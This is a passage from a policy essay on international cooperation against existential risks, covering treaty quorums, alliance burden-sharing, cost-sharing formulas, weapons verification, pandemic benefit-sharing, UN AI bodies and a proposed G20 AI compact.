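A treaty also has to get started. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies protection that works only once enough participants pay for it, such as a network for detecting epidemics across borders. It then protects everyone, including those who pay nothing.

Suppose such a network needs four members, costs each of them 1 and is worth 5 to every country once it runs. The first country to join pays 1 and gets nothing. If three have joined, the fourth pays 1 and gains 5. A fifth country would again pay 1 for nothing, since it already has the protection. In their model, the advantage of paying for protection over merely contributing to the common pool is

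(loss × effectiveness × chance that your payment completes the quorum) − cost,

where the chance also takes into account how likely the loss is.

When almost nobody is contributing, a new member is very unlikely to complete the quorum, so doubling the network's effectiveness does almost nothing to attract the first members. A large enough initial group can still sustain the network. Depending on how many cooperate at the start, the model can end with everyone cooperating, nobody cooperating, or a stable mixture of contributors and free riders.

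The model describes strategies that spread through a large population as people copy the most successful ones. Unlike the model's players, governments can promise to join a treaty only if others do. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, so no country had to go first. Kyoto had a similar clause, requiring 55 countries and 55 per cent of the industrialised world's emissions. Such clauses can get a treaty started, but they don't bring in countries that prefer to stay out, as Kyoto shows.

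### Who pays for an alliance

Military alliances also face free riding. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an alliance's largest member will pay more than its proportional share, because it gains enough from the common defence to pay for much of it whatever the smaller members do. Barrett's theory predicts the same pattern for existential risks when countries differ in size.

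NATO still fits their argument, though less closely than it used to. The alliance estimates that in 2025 the United States had about 53 per cent of the members' combined GDP and accounted for about 62 per cent of their military spending. The second figure overstates what the United States spends on its NATO allies, since American forces also operate in the Pacific and elsewhere.

The other members have been catching up. In 2014 only three of the 28 allies met the guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. In 2025 NATO expected that every member with armed forces would meet it. European members and Canada together raised their spending from about 1.4 to 2.3 per cent of GDP over that time. In June 2025 the allies agreed on a new target of 5 per cent by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core military spending, although Spain said it could do its part with much less.

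The 2 per cent guideline was a non-binding pledge with public review, an arrangement that had only a small effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The large increases in spending came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and repeated warnings from the United States that it might not defend allies that spent too little. Poland, which borders both Russian territory and Ukraine, spends about 4.5 per cent of its GDP on defence, while Spain, which is far from both, spends about 2 per cent.

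Neither pressure carries over easily to existential risk. Polish tanks protect Poland first, so Poland gets much of the benefit of its own spending, while money spent on preventing extinction protects everyone equally. The United States can also threaten to leave an ally undefended, but if it deflected an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, it would protect every country, including those that hadn't contributed.

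## Who could set the shares and enforce them

NATO could agree on a spending target because its members already had a treaty, a headquarters and a common adversary. Nobody has set such a target for existential risk, and no institution could make 190 governments meet one. Anyone who tried would have to divide the cost, find out who broke their promises, listen to countries that bear the risk without controlling it, and accept limits on their own power.

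### Dividing the cost

Suppose the world's governments agree to pay $10 billion a year into a fund for reducing existential risk. The table shows what the United States, India and New Zealand would owe under three formulas, with the cost per resident in brackets. It uses rounded population and GDP figures for 2025, and the United Nations' scale for dividing its regular budget in 2025–2027.

| | By population | By GDP | By the UN scale |
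|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $420 million ($1.20) | $2.6 billion ($7.50) | $2.2 billion ($6.30) |
| India | $1.8 billion ($1.20) | $350 million ($0.24) | $110 million ($0.08) |
| New Zealand | $6 million ($1.20) | $22 million ($4.20) | $30 million ($5.70) |

Dividing the cost in proportion to population treats every human life as equally worth protecting. But India would then pay more than four times as much as the United States, which no Indian government could defend at home when the average American's income is about 30 times the average Indian's.

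If countries split the cost in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay over a quarter of it, and Congress would ask why Americans should pay so much into a fund in which other countries could outvote them. Governments would also argue over how to measure GDP. India produces about 3.5 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates but about 8 per cent after adjusting for its lower prices, so the second measure would more than double its bill.

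The UN scale starts from each country's share of world income, gives discounts to poor and indebted countries, and caps the largest contribution at 22 per cent. The cap saves the United States about $400 million compared with the GDP formula. New Zealand pays more than its share of GDP because richer countries cover the discounts. The scale also averages income over several years, so a fast-growing country pays less than it would based on its current income, although China's share has still risen from about 1 per cent in 2000 to 20 per cent now.

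Even this compromise took hard bargaining. In 2000 the United States got its cap lowered from 25 to 22 per cent. Other governments had already fixed their budgets for the following year, so the media magnate Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the shortfall.

All three countries could gain from the fund under any of these formulas. If it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and people's willingness to pay for safety rose in proportion to their income, the fund would be worth about $35 billion a year to Americans, $4.7 billion to Indians and $290 million to New Zealanders. Each sum is well above the country's largest bill in the table. The governments would be arguing over who gets the better deal, and that dispute could still prevent an agreement.

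None of the formulas takes into account who creates the danger, which is one of the main grounds on which philosophers assign duties. The UN's peacekeeping budget comes closer, because the five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge on top of their normal rate for their special responsibility for peace. The surcharge brings the American share to about 26 per cent, but American law caps the country's payments at 25 per cent, and the unpaid difference accumulates as debt. The only penalty for a government that falls two years behind on its UN dues is the possible loss of its vote in the General Assembly.

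Many treaties use the UN scale so that their parties don't have to negotiate a new one. The Minamata Convention, which limits mercury pollution, has an indicative scale of assessments for a core budget of about $8.4 million over 2026 and 2027. A country with a 0.3 per cent share would owe roughly $13,000 a year, too little to be worth disputing. The $10 billion fund would be more than 2,000 times as large, so finance ministers would examine the formula much more carefully.

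### Checking and enforcing

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the job of inspecting for violations. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president didn't admit the truth until 1992.

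A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto or an ally with one. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

In the 1990s, countries began negotiating a binding protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. US officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They had a point, because cheating is hard to detect. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of a pathogen is easy to destroy before inspectors arrive and regrow after they leave.

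Ord's *The Precipice* put the convention's budget at $1.4 million a year, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant, and it has stayed in the low millions since. Five officials and an intern served as the secretariat when the members met in December 2025, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The delegates couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and adopted their final report on the first day of a meeting planned to last three days.

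The current talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention began after a review conference in 2022. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks for non-governmental organisations, wrote in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text by the end of the August 2026 session. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its results go to another review conference in 2027.

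The talks are further from success than that figure suggests. Each agreed paragraph is provisional, and if the whole text fails, no country has to stand by any part of it. On the first morning in August, delegates reopened paragraphs they had accepted in private, starting with the first. They also haven't settled whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding, which is the most important open question here. Even a successful text would only set up another working group to discuss verification, along with one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation.

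The talks run by consensus, so a single refusal can block a text. CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, though in August the United States also held out alone on several points. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that years of work may have been in vain if the talks fail.

Guthrie still counted the convention as a success in one respect, because biological weapons haven't spread as widely as many people feared. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, since such weapons are also unreliable and can infect the side that uses them. But even without inspectors, a ban can make a weapon disreputable, so a government that wants one has to hide it from its own scientists and allies.

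### What inspectors can and can't do

Chemical weapons are under a similar ban, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors who check declared sites. It has overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared. Its draft regular budget for 2025 was €87.6 million (OPCW, 2024), dozens of times the cost of the Biological Weapons Convention.

In October 2026 Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents, including in an attack that led to a death in England in 2018, and of systematically using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can collect evidence, but other governments have to act on it, and Russia has nuclear weapons and a Security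 Council veto. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, and restored them after the government that used the weapons fell.

Deterrence depends on both the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. In one version of Conitzer's game, if inspectors catch every violation, a penalty slightly above a quarter of the benefit deters a player from starting. If they catch half, the penalty must exceed half the benefit. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed two and a half times the benefit, which few countries could impose on the United States or China.

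AI may be easier to inspect than biology, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records that let inspectors check how the model was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock.

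A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause extinction, would go much further. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen chips may sound trivial, but a short calculation explains the limit. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the number of days they need to reach the ban is

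10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 1,800,

or about five years. A cheat with 1,600 hidden chips would need only 18 days.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Inspectors also can't count copies of a finished model as they count chips, so such a treaty would do far more to prevent new systems than to control existing ones. The leading models already exceed its limit many times, and their developers would have to stop building better ones.

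Governments have not agreed on any system for setting and enforcing shares. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported.

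An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It needs no inspectors because both sides want the messages to get through. But either side might gain by breaking the promise about military decisions, and the other couldn't easily tell from outside whether a person or a program had chosen a target. The promise resembles the ban on biological weapons in both respects, except that it isn't yet a treaty.

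### A voice for those who bear the risk

The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet because they put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from studying them. They missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds will take place between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

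The dispute is about what a country where a new disease appears should get in exchange for its samples and genetic sequences. The rest of the world needs them quickly, but only a few companies, mostly in richer countries, can turn them into vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Countries can also suffer for reporting an outbreak. When scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days.

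Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, sets out these terms. If manufacturers made 10 billion doses of a vaccine in the first year, the WHO would get 2 billion, enough to give one dose each to half of the about 4 billion people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. That would be a large improvement on 2021, but most of the early supply would still go to whoever paid for it.

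The annex has to define which manufacturers count as participating and what they must sign. Developed countries have pressed for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it impossible to identify the companies that downloaded a sequence and ask them for vaccines later. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for binding contracts with drug companies.

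In November the African Group proposed that countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data. A manufacturer would then need one agreement with the country or region for access and another with the WHO to share the benefits. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said the countries didn't want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

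James Love, who works on access to medicines, argued in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that withholding pathogen samples and data gives these countries little leverage. A pathogen with pandemic potential soon turns up in other countries, so a company that can't get it from one can get it from another. Restricting the data also slows scientists trying to make the vaccine. Love would instead impose the obligation where a product is sold. A government could refuse to approve a pandemic vaccine unless its maker had signed a contract to share it, and wouldn't need to prove whose sample the company had used.

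This looks like the stronger enforcement method, and it resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It could also reach companies in the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, if they wanted to sell in countries that had joined. But the markets that drug companies can't do without are mostly in rich countries. Countries that now hold samples would be trading weak leverage of their own for stronger leverage that others would have to use on their behalf. They are understandably hesitant after COVID-19.

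### The United Nations and AI

Most countries have nothing in AI comparable to samples that they could withhold, but the UN has given them two new places to be heard. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 experts from every region and published a preliminary report in July 2026, with a full assessment due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

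The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the same month and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs of the first meeting noted that countries still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The co-chairs of the second are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they have to seek common understandings on priorities before a UN review in September 2027.

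Neither body can order a government or a company to do anything. The panel can still help countries without their own AI specialists by giving them an assessment that neither the US government nor an AI developer wrote. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that such bodies lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Choosing experts from every region helps with legitimacy, and freedom from government influence helps with credibility.

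McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubted that the UN panel could be as neutral as its mandate requires. The panel's report warns that a few companies and countries control AI, but it also favours spreading the technology quickly, which would depend on investment from the same companies. A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's AI may find it harder to criticise that company. But a country that refuses the technology gives up its benefits and remains exposed to the same global dangers.

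A body with real power over AI would need a voting rule, and choosing one is as contentious as choosing a formula for paying. In the UN General Assembly each country has one vote, so in theory the smallest 97 of the 193 members could pass a resolution while representing fewer than one person in 20. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on money, and the United States has about 16 per cent of them, enough to block any decision that needs 85 per cent. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol uses a fairer compromise. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its committee, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority within each group. An AI body could work the same way, with AI developers' home countries in one group and all other countries in the other.

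### Sovereignty and coercion

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. He expected that broad agreement among countries would sometimes be impossible, and thought a powerful state or coalition might then have to act alone, perhaps pre-emptively, as a last resort. In a 2023 Time article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI, calling for an international ban on large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

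The argument is hard to dismiss when the threat is certain. Hardly anyone would think a border should protect a laboratory that was sure to release a virus that would kill everyone. But governments act on intelligence that may be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. A government that believes it is saving humanity can also justify almost any harm, since any number of deaths is small beside extinction.

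Coercion also tends to fall on countries that can't hit back. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, while North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons, has faced sanctions but no such attack. A government that fears the same treatment may decide to build its weapon faster and hide it better. Such fears also come up in the talks on biological weapons. When the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

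The opposite danger is that a single government or company exposes everyone to a risk they haven't accepted. Bostrom and two colleagues called one form of this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten governments can each carry out some drastic measure, such as spraying particles to cool the planet, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether it would do more good than harm. If any of them may act alone, the most mistaken one decides. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead with a harmful measure is

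1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Giving everyone a veto reverses the problem, because a single mistaken government can then stop a measure that would help.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful measure goes ahead | Chance that nobody carries out a helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 65% | Almost none |
| All ten together | Almost none | 65% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The majority rule does far better than either extreme, but the numbers hold only if governments want the same thing and make their mistakes independently. If six of them rely on the same faulty intelligence report, or would all profit from the measure, the advantage mostly disappears. A majority can also be wrong about what it owes the minority, and most people would want the countries under the spray to have more than four votes in ten.

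The best rule depends on how much harm an error would do. Nobody needs permission to test wastewater, because a useless test does little harm. For an action that could kill people everywhere and can't be reversed, such as releasing an engineered virus, a veto for every country would be reasonable. Countermeasures that carry a high response risk, including military force, need a rule almost as strict. But a veto works only if somebody can stop a government that ignores it, which again raises the question of coercion.

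### Treaties, clubs and national action

A government that wants to limit one of these hazards can seek a treaty with every other country, make a deal with a few of them, or act first within its own borders.

| | Advantage | Weakness | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Includes the countries that bear the risk, and leaves a dangerous project nowhere to move | A few countries can hold it up for years | Biological Weapons Convention |
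| Small club | Can act quickly if it includes those who control the hazard | Outsiders have no say, and members may mainly protect their own interests | The American-Chinese dialogue on AI |
| National action | Has courts and police behind it | Rivals may not follow, and it can impose costs abroad | American controls on AI chips |

A small club of countries may form for a purpose other than safety. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and the supply chains behind AI, as Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reported. The declaration is about security of supply rather than limits on what its members may build, but the same countries could use their position to set safety conditions.

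A single government can also impose binding conditions on AI in other countries when it controls something they need. In the same month, the US Commerce Department issued a licence rule covering advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them remotely, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The five countries had no vote on the rule. Its aim is to keep an American lead, which may or may not make anyone safer.

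### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that falls between a club and a universal treaty. Britain will chair the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

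- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to keep. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If nobody knows how to guarantee control, governments could sign this promise in good faith and still break it. The second and third are more practical because an outsider can check whether a developer reported an incident within a set number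 of days or let independent experts test a model. The proposal doesn't yet give such details, and it includes no penalties or division of costs. The institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The G20 agreed on principles for AI in 2019, but they aren't binding, and American and Chinese companies have raced each other ever since. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of rivalry in the group's statements on AI. Turobov sees this as a foundation for cooperation, but it may equally show that diplomats leave out whatever they can't agree on.

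Burnham has some support. At the 2025 G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact with human oversight, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. Xi has called for AI to always remain under human control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "past time" for international rules, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

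The main obstacle is the United States, whose companies build the most capable models. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Business Standard reported, he said he opposed any form of "robust regulation" that would stifle the technology. Daily Sabah quoted the word as "globalist", not "robust". The difference matters because a president who objects only to foreign control might accept strict domestic rules. So far the government has put little money into domestic regulation. The American institute that tests AI models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*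 (2026).

Trump doesn't oppose every agreement. He accepted the incident channel with China and the principle of human control over military decisions, neither of which gives an international body authority over American companies. The United States might therefore sign a compact limited to sharing incident reports and recognising one another's tests. It almost certainly wouldn't sign one with inspectors and penalties while Trump is president, and his term runs until January 2029.

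The other members could go ahead without him, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a summit in Johannesburg that the United States boycotted. Their agreement on AI would then leave out the country where the leading developers are based. It could still affect those companies if the members required independent testing of AI sold in their markets, which include the European Union, India and Japan. Those governments would have to be willing to go without the best models if the companies refused, and none has yet said that it is.
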